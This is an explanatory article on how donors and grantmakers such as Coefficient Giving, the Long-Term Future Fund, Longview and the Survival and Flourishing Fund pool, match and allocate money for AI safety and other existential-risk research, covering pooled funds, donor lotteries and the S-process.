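# How philanthropists pool, match and coordinate money for existential risk research

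## Who pays for research on existential risk?

A small number of private donors pay for much of the research on reducing existential risks, so how they divide the costs has a large influence on which research happens. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future potential, such as a collapse of civilisation that people could survive but never recover from. The field is concerned mainly with advanced artificial intelligence (AI), engineered pandemics and nuclear war.

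Research on existential risk falls into four fields. Technical AI safety is the engineering and mathematics of making AI systems do what their designers intend, and of noticing when they do not. Coefficient Giving, the largest grantmaker in the field, reported in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) that its biggest grant for such work was $160 million to Resolution, a new organisation led by the researcher Geoffrey Irving. AI governance concerns the laws, standards and institutions that constrain the companies and states developing AI. In its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025), the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which organises grants for the investor Jaan Tallinn, recommended $756,000 for the Centre for the Governance of AI, $696,000 of it on condition that other donors gave too.

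Biosecurity work aims to prevent and contain engineered or accidental pandemics. A call for proposals from Coefficient, reprinted in *Open Thread 428* of the blog Astral Codex Ten, covered protective equipment, clean indoor air, the overlap between AI and biology, and policy. In the same 2025 round, the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $1.5 million for SecureDNA, which checks orders for synthetic DNA against known dangerous sequences. Work on nuclear risk aims to make war less likely or to help people survive its aftermath. The closest example in that round is a $30,000 grant to the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, which studies how to produce food if a nuclear winter or another catastrophe ruined harvests.

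### Why markets and governments pay for so little of it

A public good is one whose supplier cannot exclude anyone from the benefit, and which one person can enjoy without leaving less for others. A lower chance of human extinction is a nearly pure example. Suppose that $1 billion of research would make the world safer by an amount that each of its 8 billion inhabitants would value at $1. The benefit would be eight times the cost, but no company could collect it, because people who refused to pay would be just as safe as those who paid. A government that counted only the benefit to its own citizens would have more reason to fund the research, but still too little. The United States, with about 340 million people, would weigh $340 million of benefit against the $1 billion cost and decline. A national science agency has the same problem, because it answers to the taxpayers of one country. Future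 people may have the most to gain, but they cannot fund the research or vote for it.

The public-good argument predicts that this research will get some funding but too little, and that is what one finds. AI companies can sell a model that reliably follows instructions, so they have a commercial reason to pay for some safety work. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a running digest kept by a platform for public grant proposals, reports that the chipmaker NVIDIA has promised computing power worth $250 million over five years for British research on the safety and security of AI agents. It also lists AI Forge, a programme of two US government agencies that offers universities awards of about $1.5 million. The argument applies most strongly to work that nobody can sell, such as advice to governments or plans for feeding people after a war.

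Altruistic donors partly avoid the free-rider problem because they care about benefits to strangers, but they face a smaller version of it among themselves. Investors want to be early because early money buys the most equity. But according to Lightcone Commons, a platform on which funders share the cost of grants, "In nonprofit funding, everyone wants to be last". If two donors both want a laboratory to survive, each would rather the other paid, so that it can keep its own money for projects that only it cares about. Both therefore have a reason to wait, and the laboratory may run out of money while they do.

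### Funders, grantmakers and grantees

Funders, the people or foundations whose money is given away, often leave the choice of grants to someone else. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna give mainly through their foundation, Good Ventures, which never built a large staff to pick projects. Tuna told Stanford PACS (2026), a centre for the study of philanthropy, that the couple instead worked with GiveWell, a charity evaluator, to create a separate project whose research any like-minded donor could use. That project became Coefficient Giving, which directed over $1 billion across all its causes in 2025. Its chief executive, Berger (2026), writes in *2025 Letter from the CEO* that more than $200 million of that came from donors other than Good Ventures.

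A pooled fund combines money from several donors, and shared decision-makers choose the grants. The Global Catastrophic Risks Fund is a small example. Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) reports that the fund directed over $1 million to AI projects in those six months. A donor adviser, such as Longview Philanthropy, advises rich clients on which grants to make, while the clients keep holding their own money. Evaluators are individuals who judge applications and advise funders.

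The grantee is the organisation or person who does the work. Redwood Research, a technical AI safety laboratory, is a typical large one. Smith (2026) reports in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* that Coefficient helped it get started and still funds it. A grantee can also be a funder. BlueDot Impact, which trains people for careers in AI safety, received $25.6 million from Coefficient in 2025 and now makes its own grants.

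A funding gap is the difference between what a project or fund could use well and what it expects to receive. A laboratory that could spend $3 million well next year, and expects $2.2 million, has a gap of $800,000. The size of the gap therefore depends on what counts as using money well. When Luke Muehlhauser of Coefficient published *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), a commenter replied with the names of five good organisations able to absorb an extra $10 million. Muehlhauser answered that a group Coefficient admires may still have a gap for several reasons. It may be looking for other donors to avoid depending on one. It may have found new uses for money since its last grant, or be waiting for staff to review it. Or the extra spending might do some good, but less than Coefficient requires of the last dollar it grants. In that last case, the two sides would agree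 on the facts about the organisation but disagree about how much good a grant should have to do.

The counterfactual is what would have happened without a gift, including where the money would otherwise have gone. Suppose a donor gives the laboratory $100,000, but another funder would have given it $70,000 if she hadn't. Her gift in effect pays for $30,000 of extra laboratory work and $70,000 of whatever the other funder chooses next. Grantmakers call this displacement "funging". Whether it should bother her depends on how much she trusts the other funder's judgement.

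### How the donors arrived

Large private grants for AI safety research date from 2015. In January of that year Elon Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with dangerous technologies, which used the gift to run an open competition and chose 37 research projects that July. Tuna and Moskovitz gave the institute $1 million at around the same time, according to Forbes India's *Change agents*. In 2017 their foundation gave $30 million to OpenAI, then a small nonprofit. The team advising them, Open Philanthropy, had begun making AI grants in 2015. It renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, explaining the change as a move from one main philanthropic partner to several major donors (Coefficient Giving, 2025).

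The next two funders started small. The Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that promotes using evidence and reasoning to do good, set up the Long-Term Future Fund in 2017 to pool donations and make modest grants, many of them to individuals. Its managers explained in *Long Term Future Fund April 2019 grant decisions* (2019) that an unexpected donation of about $715,000 had led them to reopen applications for two weeks. They granted $923,150 in that round, most of which that donation could have covered. By the time the fund closed in August 2026, it had made more than 820 grants totalling just under $35 million.

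The Survival and Flourishing Fund followed in 2019. Its *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* show that it distributed $2.01 million in the first round, about $5.4 million over the two rounds of 2020 and $19.4 million over the two rounds of 2021. The foundation of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX entered the field in 2022 and collapsed with the exchange later that year.

### The main funders in 2025 and 2026

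The figures below come from the November 2026 edition of Manifund's bulletin and cover only AI safety, as far as Manifund could separate it from other causes. They include training, policy work and computing costs as well as research itself.

| Funder | What it is | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Grantmaker, mainly for Good Ventures | $409m | $1bn |
| OpenAI Foundation | Nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI | $0 | $250m |
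| Longview Philanthropy | Donor adviser with some funds of its own | $60m | $200m |
| Macroscopic | Swiss nonprofit | $30m | $100m |
| Astralis Foundation | British and Swedish foundation that pools donors' money | no figure | $100m |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Grant process for Tallinn, joined by Moskovitz in 2026 | $35m | $64m |
| Lightcone Commons | Platform on which funders share costs | $0 | $45m |
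| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | Multi-donor fund for urgent grants | about $15m | $40m |
| Schmidt Sciences | Science foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt | $10m | $20m |
| BlueDot Impact | Training organisation that makes small grants | about $0 | $11m |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | Programme of the German investor Jan Beckers | no figure | about $10m |
| Manifund | Platform for public proposals and individual grantmakers | $6m | $8m |
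| Transformative AI Fund | Successor to the Long-Term Future Fund | $1.2m | $4m |

The columns add up to about $566 million and $1.85 billion, but both sums count some money twice. Coefficient's support for BlueDot can appear again when BlueDot makes grants. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund sent $1.75 million through Manifund in 2025, and the Long-Term Future Fund put about $2 million of its remaining money into the first round of Lightcone Commons. Manifund judges that the overlap does not change the overall picture much, which seems right given these amounts.

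Some figures in the table are much more reliable than others. The Survival and Flourishing Fund reports a total of $34.33 million recommended in 2025, which matches the table. Coefficient Giving reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 for technical AI safety, security and the training of new people, and expects to pass $1 billion in 2026. Manifund reached its higher figure for 2025 by adding two of Coefficient's public grant lists, one for AI ($324.3 million) and one for global catastrophic risks more broadly ($85 million). Those lists omit some large grants, including the one to Resolution. Commitments can also differ from annual spending because some grants cover more than one year, such as Redwood's latest award of more than $70 million over two years.

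The $200 million figure for Longview comes from a hiring page that the organisation has since taken down. An earlier edition of the same digest, posted to the Effective Altruism Forum as *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026), gave $350 million instead. Macroscopic's "up to $100m" covers all its interests, including animal welfare. The OpenAI Foundation names "AI Resilience" as one of its three initial priorities, but by November 2026 it had not published a list of grants for it. Manifund's estimate for the foundation starts from a statement in June that more than $130 million was close to final.

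### How concentrated the money is

Coefficient accounts for about 72% of the table's total for 2025 and 54% of the expected total for 2026. Its share falls even though its giving more than doubles, largely because the OpenAI Foundation enters with $250 million. The three largest entries still make up 78% of the expected 2026 total.

Counting rows also overstates the number of independent funders. According to Manifund, Tallinn is paying $34.10 million and Moskovitz $29.03 million in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main 2026 round, and both men also fund Lightcone Commons. A research group with grants from Coefficient, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Lightcone Commons may believe it has three sources of income when most of that money comes from two men.

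Several of these donors' fortunes are tied to the AI industry, whose risks they pay people to study. Tallinn made money from Skype and cryptocurrency, and *URGENT — Someone Is Funding YOU To Help Lower P(Doom) Right Now!* (Shapira, 2026) describes him as one of the largest shareholders in the AI company Anthropic. The OpenAI Foundation's wealth is largely its stake in OpenAI. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz are both heavily exposed to the value of AI companies, in which case a crash would shrink several budgets at once. The evidence on Moskovitz is mixed. Forbes India estimated the couple's Anthropic stake at $500 million, compared with about $21 billion in his personal fortune and their foundation, and reported that they had moved the stake into a nonprofit vehicle. That valuation predates Anthropic's stock market listing, and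 his other holdings may well rise and fall with AI too.

The money is just as lopsided by subject. About 86% of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 grant money went to AI and 7.5% to biosecurity, if each organisation is classified by its main line of work. The AI share could be between 82% and 89%, depending on how one classifies groups that do several kinds of work. Nearly all the biosecurity money went to one charity, SecureBio, which received $754,000 for itself and the $1.5 million for SecureDNA. Coefficient Giving also favours AI, but less heavily. Its biosecurity grants came to $30 million in 2024 and $65 million in 2025, and in both years it committed between five and six times as much to its AI work. By September 2026 its biosecurity grants for the year had passed $150 million.

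These donors give far less to nuclear risk. Longview runs a Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund but publishes no total for it. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 list includes no grant to a group devoted to preventing nuclear war. Its grants for all global catastrophes other than AI and pandemics totaled roughly $160,000, about half of one percent of the round.

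## Why do donors pool their money, and how do pooled funds work?

Coefficient Giving has 119 people working on grants, by Manifund's count. A donor with $5,000 or even $100,000 to give away can hardly hire even one grantmaker. Donors to a pooled fund share a small staff, and in exchange they let that staff decide where their money goes.

### What a donor gains

Pooling mainly gives a donor access to projects she would otherwise never hear of. EA Funds, the arm of the Centre for Effective Altruism that runs several pooled funds, argues that individual donors mostly notice organisations with communications staff and established networks. Those organisations are the least likely to need more money, largely because they are the easiest to find. A physics student who wants $7,500 to spend four months moving into AI safety has no communications staff but can apply to a fund. Between March 2022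 and March 2023, the Long-Term Future Fund, until recently the field's best-known small pool, received 878 applications and funded 263 of them, at an average of $34,600 each.

Reading hundreds of applications also teaches fund managers to judge them. A manager who has seen many similar projects knows what usually goes wrong, can introduce applicants to one another, and notices when nobody is applying to do work that is needed.

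Pooling also saves on the costs of checking a recipient, drawing up an agreement and sending the money, which hardly depend on the size of the gift. Suppose they come to $2,000 of somebody's time. If twenty donors each gave $2,000 to the same $40,000 project and did this work separately, they would spend another $40,000 on it, while a fund would do it once for $2,000.

A fund that already holds money can also make grants without first finding a donor. Longview Philanthropy says its grantmakers can act on urgent opportunities within days. It reports that its public fund's largest award of 2024 was $733,000 in emergency support for six European civil society groups working on the European Union's AI Act.

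These arguments rest on how the work is organised, not on measured results, and most come from people who raise money for funds. In *Effective Altruism Funds*, Giving What We Can, a charity that advises donors, also favours funds because the field changes quickly and its results are hard to measure. But that difficulty also makes it hard to tell whether a fund's managers choose well. *Evaluation report — Longview’s Emerging Challenges Fund* (Townsend, 2023), Giving What We Can's review of Longview's public fund, drew on public statements and private documents, including the reasoning behind a selection of grants. Such a review can catch careless thinking, but it provides little evidence of whether the grants lowered any risk.

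### What she gives up

A donor to a pool has no vote on its grants. In 2022 the Long-Term Future Fund paid $200,000 to three people building Manifold Markets, a website where users bet play money on future events. When fund manager Linchuan Zhang appealed for donations the following year, a commenter called this one of the fund's worst grants because the company already had investors. Austin Chen, one of the three recipients, replied that the investors came later and that the founders had raised only $22,000 in grants at the time. According to the fund's report for the period (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), Zhang, who had investigated the application, was broadly glad of the grant but more confused about its value than before, partly because money had since become much scarcer. Donors who had given to the fund to support AI safety research could read these explanations only after the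 money had been spent.

People who agree about the risks can still want different things from a fund. One reader of Longview's 2025 appeal endorsed its Frontier AI Fund but not its Digital Sentience Fund, which supports work on whether AI systems might have experiences that matter morally. The reader wanted research on what kinds of digital mind should exist in the far future, and expected the fund to pay for general field-building instead. The fund's manager replied that the far future was the aim, and that building the field was one of the best ways to pursue it. Choosing a fund with a narrow scope gives a donor back only a little control.

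Fees are a smaller concern. Lightcone Commons adds 5% to grants, with 3% going to the platform and 2% to its evaluators, and charges lower rates for large sums. At the full rate, a donor pays $105 for each $100 that reaches a project, so she comes out ahead if grants made through the platform are more than 5% better than those she would have chosen herself. The Long-Term Future Fund took nothing from donations and raised its running costs separately from other donors.

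A fund's response times can vary widely. The median applicant to the Long-Term Future Fund in 2022 and early 2023 heard back in 29 days. But one person who applied at the end of April 2023 reported having no decision after about four months and two unanswered emails, which the fund apologised for missing.

EA Funds concedes that some well-informed and well-connected donors may find better opportunities than its managers do. For example, a researcher may know that a good colleague is about to run out of money. But she could tell a fund about the colleague, so her advantage is greatest when time is short, her knowledge is hard to pass on, or she thinks the managers' judgement is wrong.

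### From gift to grant at the Long-Term Future Fund

A donor who gave $1,000 to the Long-Term Future Fund in August 2023 was legally giving to Effective Ventures, the charity that housed the fund, and her money joined other donors' gifts in a common balance. The managers aimed to spend that balance within months because they did not claim to know whether the money would do more good in ten years, they could not invest it as aggressively as a foundation could, and donors had complained in the past when money sat idle.

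Anyone could apply to the Long-Term Future Fund, and its *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?* (2023) describes how the fund assessed applications. One manager, the principal investigator, studied the application's benefits, drawbacks and cost and scored it from −5 to +5. Other managers could also score it. The fund approved the grant if the average score exceeded a threshold, which depended on how much money was available. The threshold was 2.0 until November 2022, then 2.5 until July 2023, and 2.9 in August 2023.

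An application that scored 4.5, 2 and 2, for example, would average about 2.8, so the same application would have passed in July and failed in August. The managers treated the scores as rough. They mostly used them to judge whether an application would clear the threshold, and scored obvious acceptances and rejections less carefully.

An extra gift lowered the threshold slightly, so it paid for something the fund would otherwise have turned down, rather than for a share of the average grant. To show donors what their gifts might fund, two of the managers ranked six months of real applications by score and wrote fictional grants to match them. With $1 million for the half-year, the fund might pay a technology policy consultant $50,000 to advise a think tank's new division on existential risk. With $5 million, it could also spend $15,000 on sending ten to twenty materials engineers to a conference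 on biological risks. With $10 million, it might give a student $2,000 to present a paper that the managers themselves did not think important. The August threshold lay between the $1 million and $5 million levels, so the donor's $1,000 would have helped fund a grant in that range.

Averaging tends to reward projects that nobody dislikes. To counter this, the managers usually funded an application when one of them was very excited and the others were neutral, because they expected a few big successes to account for most of the fund's value. They were more divided over a $99,330 grant to Alignment Ecosystem Development, which maintains websites for newcomers to AI safety. Zhang, Parikh and colleagues (2024) report in *May 2023 to March 2024* that the principal investigator strongly supported the grant, but two managers who had looked closely were not convinced that it met the standard. They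 worried that the group had taken on too many projects and that weak websites might put newcomers off. The grant went to a vote and passed.

The fund did not always pay grants as soon as it approved them. Over those eleven months it accepted 159 applications and recommended $6.29 million, but paid out $5.36 million on 141 grants. Every grant had to fit the charitable purposes of the body that housed the fund, and many recipients had no organisation of their own to receive the money. Robert Miles, who makes videos explaining AI safety, received his $121,575 through Ashgro, a charity that handles money and paperwork for projects without legal status.

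The last step was to tell donors what their money had bought. The fund's best reports were unusually open, and included the case against a grant and the managers' later doubts. But the reports also had gaps, because some grantees asked for privacy. In the same eleven months, 25 grantees receiving a total of $790,251 asked for anonymity, and another 13 receiving $529,819 asked for no public report at all. Together those sums equal about a quarter of the money paid out. Some of this work was sensitive, such as a study of security weaknesses in new biotechnology. But Zhang had become warier of anonymous grants, and suspected that other grantees merely found it annoying to have their funding source made public.

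### What the fund gave, and how it ended

EA Funds reports that the fund has made 820 grants totalling just under $35 million, or about $43,000 a grant. Other records broadly support the count. The payout reports for January 2022 to March 2024 add up to 468 grants and $17.5 million, so half of the money went out in those 27 months. EA Funds' *Grants Database* lists 1,591 grants across all its funds between 2017 and 2025, and 820 would be about half of them. The database can't be used to check the exact dollar total, because it leaves out grants whose recipients wanted privacy.

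Manifund reads the database as showing $5 million to $6 million in grants a year through 2024. That can't hold for every year, since eight such years would total more than $40 million. The payout reports imply about $9 million a year in 2022 and early 2023, and far less in the early years. Giving fell sharply after 2024. The database shows 20 grants worth $1.2 million in 2025 and 13 worth $690,000 in the first half of 2026, although a separate chart on the EA Funds site puts the 2026 figure at $1.52 million.

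The fund had been under pressure since late 2022. Applications rose from 35 a month in the second half of 2021 to 90 a month in early 2023, while money for the whole field became scarcer. In July 2023 the fund held $993,000, about what it had been spending each month that spring. The managers put on hold roughly the bottom 40% of the grants that had cleared the threshold. The acceptance rate fell from 37% in the period up to April 2023 to 19% over the next eleven months.

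The fund's money also came from a less varied group of donors than it appeared, because Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient Giving was then called, had supplied about 45% of it in 2022. Asya Bergal, who chaired the fund, also worked at Open Philanthropy. Both sides wanted more distance, so Bergal stepped down and Open Philanthropy replaced its direct grants with a temporary match of other people's donations.

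The fund deliberately chose mostly part-time managers. In mid-2023 it had four permanent managers and five guests. It wanted people who spent most of their week doing research, policy work or building organisations, so that they would judge applications from experience. This left little time for administration. EA Funds said it replaced written reports with a database because the reports came out too slowly and took up time that managers could spend on applications. The database lists grants without the reasons for them, and the last written report covers grants up to March 2024, so anyone who gave in the fund's final two years never received a full account of its reasoning.

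In August 2026 the managers of the Long-Term Future Fund stepped back and closed it. *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* gives one manager's reasons, which it says colleagues might not share. When the fund began, few others made grants for AI safety, but by 2026 several organisations were doing so on a large scale. The managers also had other work that seemed more valuable, such as Lightcone Commons, which Oliver Habryka had just founded. The grants this manager liked best, to individuals, companies and projects close to policy and advocacy, also caused the most legal and reputational trouble for the Centre for Effective Altruism. Over time the manager had begun to rule out applications to avoid causing the charity such trouble.

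The fund still had about $3.7 million when it closed, three times what it recorded giving in 2025, which suggests that by the end it was short of managers' attention rather than money. The managers set aside about $2.8 million for existing applicants and similar projects, mostly through the first round of Lightcone Commons, and $0.9 million for a successor. Habryka was both a manager of the fund and the founder of the platform receiving much of its money. Lightcone waived its fees on the transfer to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. A commenter welcomed that but said the larger risk was bias in who received grants, since in a field this small many applicants would be friends or former colleagues of the people deciding.

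The managers could have handed the fund's name to a new team. They decided against it because the fund's record reflected the judgement of particular people, and donors had trusted those people. Donors to a small pool are paying for the judgement of its managers, which they can lose when three or four people change jobs.

When the Long-Term Future Fund and Longview's public fund closed in 2026, Giving What We Can's Risks and Resilience Fund lost both of its recipients. It had split its money between them since 2023. According to *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* (2026), Giving What We Can approached eight possible replacements and found only one ready for evaluation, Longview's Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund. It did not want to put everything into nuclear policy, so it will hold much or all of the money that donors gave from October onwards until a new set of evaluations in early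 2027. Longview, meanwhile, had suggested that its own donors give to the Risks and Resilience Fund next.

### The Transformative AI Fund

EA Funds opened the successor, the Transformative AI Fund, on the day it announced the closure. Lowe Lundin, who previously ran AI grantmaking at the Astralis Foundation, leads the new fund full-time, and EA Funds began looking for a second grantmaker. Caleb Parikh, who led the old fund, is an adviser. The new fund has a narrower scope and supports work on pandemics and nuclear weapons only where they overlap with AI.

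Like the old fund, the new one provides small first grants. EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund* gives a typical range of $10,000 to $150,000 and says that grants will rarely exceed $300,000. Larger grantmakers seldom make grants this small, and a pilot project of this size often can't run without one. EA Funds expects most of these grants to achieve little and a few to achieve enough to justify the rest. It also expects much more money to reach the field soon, and thinks that new organisations must exist before they can receive it.

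The new design addresses the complaints about the old one. Applications stay open all year, a full-time team is supposed to reply reliably, and EA Funds promises quarterly public reports that explain representative grants. But it gives up the idea on which the Long-Term Future Fund was built. The manager who wrote the closing notice doubts that full-time grantmaking suits people who want to develop deep views, because full-time grantmakers spend too little time near the work and find it hard to back promising but unfashionable ideas. EA Funds points instead to its Animal Welfare Fund, which grew quickly after Karolina Sarek took it over full-time and hired a team. Both could be right, since a full-time team could make a fund more reliable but less insightful. A fund that makes small grants to strangers probably needs reliability first.

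There was little to judge the new fund by in its first months. On 1 November 2026 the public database listed none of its grants, though it also listed none from any other EA fund for that quarter. The fund gave a response time of six to eight weeks but warned that waits could be longer. It still belongs to the Centre for Effective Altruism, so the legal friction that hampered its predecessor could return. EA Funds says it is working on processes to reduce that friction.

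### Pools for people with more to give

Longview Philanthropy's largest service is advising donors who give at least $1 million a year. Longview Philanthropy's *Grantmaking* describes a two-stage investigation. Early on, staff consider what would happen if Longview did not recommend the grant, and by the end at least two of them must consider the opportunity exceptional. The client then receives a written case that includes the best argument against the grant and numerical predictions of what it will achieve. If the client approves, Longview checks the recipient's governance and registration, helps move the money, and later reviews whether it would make the same grant again. Unlike a donor to a pooled fund, the client makes the final decision on each grant.

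People who give more than $100,000 can instead join Longview's private funds for frontier AI, digital sentience and nuclear weapons policy, where Longview's grantmakers choose the grants. Only the donors receive reports on these funds. Longview values this privacy because it lets Longview back riskier or confidential projects, but it also gives outsiders less chance to notice mistakes.

Smaller donors could give to the Emerging Challenges Fund, which Longview launched in August 2022 to support work whose value it could explain to the public. In 2025 the fund took in $1.5 million from 2,171 donors, about $690 each, and made six grants. That was equal to about 2% of the more than $75 million Longview directed that year, and less than two advisory clients at the minimum level would have brought in. Longview announced in *Emerging Challenges Fund* that it was closing the fund to new donations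 after September 2026, because running a public fund across several causes took sustained attention and Longview was better at advising major donors. By then, more than 2,000 people had given over $3.5 million. The decision makes sense for Longview, but it removes one of the few professionally managed options open to someone with $500.

The Astralis Foundation's main vehicle is a pooled fund called Shared Horizons. Its money comes from well over a dozen donors in several countries, none of whom dominates. Astralis refuses gifts from major AI companies and their employees, from governments, and from political parties active in AI policy. That independence matters because several of the largest fortunes in the field depend on how well the AI industry does. Astralis directs the money towards AI safety in Europe and Asia, including China, and finds projects itself instead of taking applications.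 In its first 18 months it gave more than $30 million to just over 15 grantees, or roughly $2 million each, a scale the Long-Term Future Fund never approached.

Coefficient Giving built its programmes on one couple's fortune and, since changing its name, has presented them as funds that others can join. It is looking for people who give more than $250,000 a year, and in October 2026 it appointed Joe Huston to expand its advice to major philanthropists. A new donor gets the use of 43 grant staff on AI teams but does not get influence, since a gift of $250,000 would be less than 0.1% of the grants that Coefficient's Navigating Transformative AI Fund lists for 2025. The donor would also need to ask whether Good Ventures would have paid for the same grants anyway.

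| Fund or service | Who can give | Who chooses the grants | What donors learn afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Future Fund (closed August 2026) | Anyone | Managers, most of them part-time | Public database; written reports up to March 2024 |
| Transformative AI Fund | Anyone | Full-time team | Quarterly public reports, from late 2026 |
| Emerging Challenges Fund (closing) | Anyone, until September 2026 | Longview's grantmakers | Public annual report |
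| Longview's private funds | Donors of more than $100,000 | Longview's grantmakers | Private reports |
| Longview's advice | Donors of at least $1m a year | The donor, on Longview's recommendation | Follow-up on each grant |
| Shared Horizons | Donors who meet Astralis's gift policy | Astralis | Some grantees' names, but no totals on its website |
| Coefficient Giving's funds | Donors of more than $250,000 a year | Coefficient's staff | Public lists that omit some large grants |

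### Donor lotteries

A donor lottery pools money without appointing managers. Several people pay into a pot, a random draw picks one of them, and the winner decides which charities receive the whole pot. Each person's chance of winning equals their share of the pot, so someone who puts $5,000 into a $100,000 pot has a 5% chance of directing all of it.

On average she directs as much money as before. She has a 5% chance of directing $100,000 and otherwise directs nothing, so her average is 0.05 × $100,000 = $5,000. The same holds for any stake. If she puts in *x* dollars and the pot is *P*, her chance of winning is *x*/*P*, so her average is *x*/*P* × *P* = *x*.

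A donor lottery changes the amount of research behind each dollar. Suppose that 40 hours of reading and interviews would let a donor find grants that do 20% more good. If she has $5,000 to give, the improvement is worth $1,000, or $25 an hour, and she may sensibly decide not to bother. If twenty such donors all do the research, they spend 800 hours to improve $100,000 of giving by $20,000. If they instead hold a lottery to choose who allocates the whole $100,000, the winner can achieve the same improvement in 40 hours. Before the draw, each donor can still expect an improvement of $1,000, but for an average of two hours' work. The winner also has good reason to spend as much as 200 hours, which would be absurd for $5,000.

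Participants in a donor lottery do not have to trust one another's judgement the way donors to an ordinary fund must trust its managers'. A donor who puts $5,000 into a $100,000 pot gives up control of her $5,000 for a one-in-twenty chance of deciding where the whole pot goes. If she loses, the winner may give the pot to something she thinks useless, but the other participants would have spent their $95,000 on their own favourites anyway.

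The drawback is that she will probably not get to direct any money. This should matter little to a donor who cares about the total good done, because $100,000 is small next to the hundreds of millions that the field receives each year, and the last dollar of it can do about as much good as the first. It matters more to someone who wants to learn by giving, since nineteen of the twenty donors get no practice. The winner may also be lazy, or lack the contacts through which a fund hears about small projects. A lottery is clearly the wrong choice for a donor who already knows of a project that needs $5,000 this month.

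A winner who doubts her own judgement can still give the pot to a fund, and she will have more funds to choose from than she had with $5,000. A pot slightly above $100,000 would meet the minimum for Longview's private funds, which none of the twenty donors could have joined alone.

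## How does the S-process turn several judgements into one set of grants?

The S-process gives each evaluator a separate budget, and software works out which projects they would pay for if they took turns spending, so they don't need to agree. By contrast, managers of the Long-Term Future Fund made grants from a common balance, and when they disagreed about an application, they averaged their scores or took a vote. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF's "S-process" for making grant recommendations*, the AI researcher Andrew Critch developed the S-process with Jaan Tallinn and Oliver Habryka. The "S" stands for "simulation", because funders and evaluators can change their inputs and immediately see which grants would follow, though only the last run of the round counts.

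### From application to grant

Funders first choose the evaluators. Rounds used to have six, but those in 2024 and 2025 had twelve. For the 2021 round, Tallinn looked for people with varied outlooks, mixed newcomers with returning evaluators, and made the final selection partly at random. Evaluators may stay anonymous, as three of the twelve did in 2025. An application normally enters the round only after receiving a speculation grant, a fast grant that the fund later deducts from the round's award.

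The evaluators then declare their conflicts of interest, and their colleagues vote on whether each conflict is serious enough that the evaluator must stand aside. An evaluator who stands aside can answer questions about the applicant but can't fund it. Any of the others still can, whereas on a small committee one person standing aside could defeat an application.

Next, each evaluator draws a marginal value function for each application she assesses, a curve showing how much good the next dollar would do given what the project has already received. The software does not let the curve rise, so a later dollar is never worth more than an earlier one. The units are arbitrary because only the ratios between an evaluator's own numbers affect her choices. If she doubled every number on all her curves, her choices would stay the same.

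Evaluators originally described each curve with three numbers: the value of the first dollar, the amount beyond which more money would be useless, and how much the line between those points should bend. By 2024 they could build curves from several straight segments. Zvi Mowshowitz, an evaluator, writes in *Thoughts on the Survival and Flourishing Fund 2024 Round* (2024) that this let him give a project's first $100,000 very high priority and anything after that little or none. A single straight line can't express this view. If the line falls from 10 at the first dollar to 0 at $100,000, the value of another dollar is only 5 at $50,000, and an evaluator with other uses for money worth 5 a dollar will stop there.

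The evaluators discuss their curves in meetings, three or four in 2024, each lasting about three hours. They choose topics by approval voting, in which everyone votes for as many as they like, and start with the most popular (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2023). The software also highlights the applications on which their curves differ most. Between meetings they read, interview applicants and redraw their curves. Discussion may change their minds, but they don't have to agree, because each evaluator will spend a separate budget.

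Funders also draw curves, but theirs show how much they value money distributed through each evaluator. A funder might value the first dollar that passes through one evaluator very highly and the millionth much less, because the evaluator will have used up her best ideas by then. These curves determine each evaluator's budget. When a round has more than one funder, each draws its own. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute joined Tallinn as a funder, and the published list shows $1.55 million of its money going to four organisations. The S-process recommended only $251,000 of Tallinn's money for the same four.

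The funders then make the final decision and can adjust the amounts. They may also use what they have learned to support applicants that the process passed over. In 2023 the S-process recommended $223,000 for Max Tegmark's research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Tallinn had already independently decided to give the group $1 million.

### A worked example

Suppose an evaluator, Ana, has $80,000 to divide between two projects, X and Y. She thinks X's marginal value falls in a straight line from 10 with no funding to 0 at $100,000, and Y's likewise falls from 6 to 0 at $120,000. If X has received *x* thousand dollars and Y has received *y* thousand, she values the next dollar at 10 − *x*/10 for X and 6 − *y*/20 for Y.

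Ana's first $40,000 all goes to X, because X's value doesn't fall to 6 until then. After that she keeps the two values level. Y's line is half as steep, so Y receives two dollars for every one that X receives. Her money runs out when

10 − *x*/10 = 6 − *y*/20 and *x* + *y* = 80,

which gives X about $53,300 and Y about $26,700, with both values at about 4.67. By her own curves no other division would do more good, because any dollar she moved would go somewhere it was worth less.

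A second evaluator, Ben, agrees with Ana about Y but thinks X is worthless. His favourite is project Z, which Ana thinks is worthless. He draws Z's value as a line that falls from 8 to 0 at $80,000. A funder with $120,000 trusts Ana somewhat more, so the funder's curve for Ana falls from 10 to 0 at $160,000, and the curve for Ben falls from 7.5 to 0 at $120,000. The same arithmetic gives Ana $80,000 and Ben $40,000, at which point the funder values another dollar through either of them at 5.

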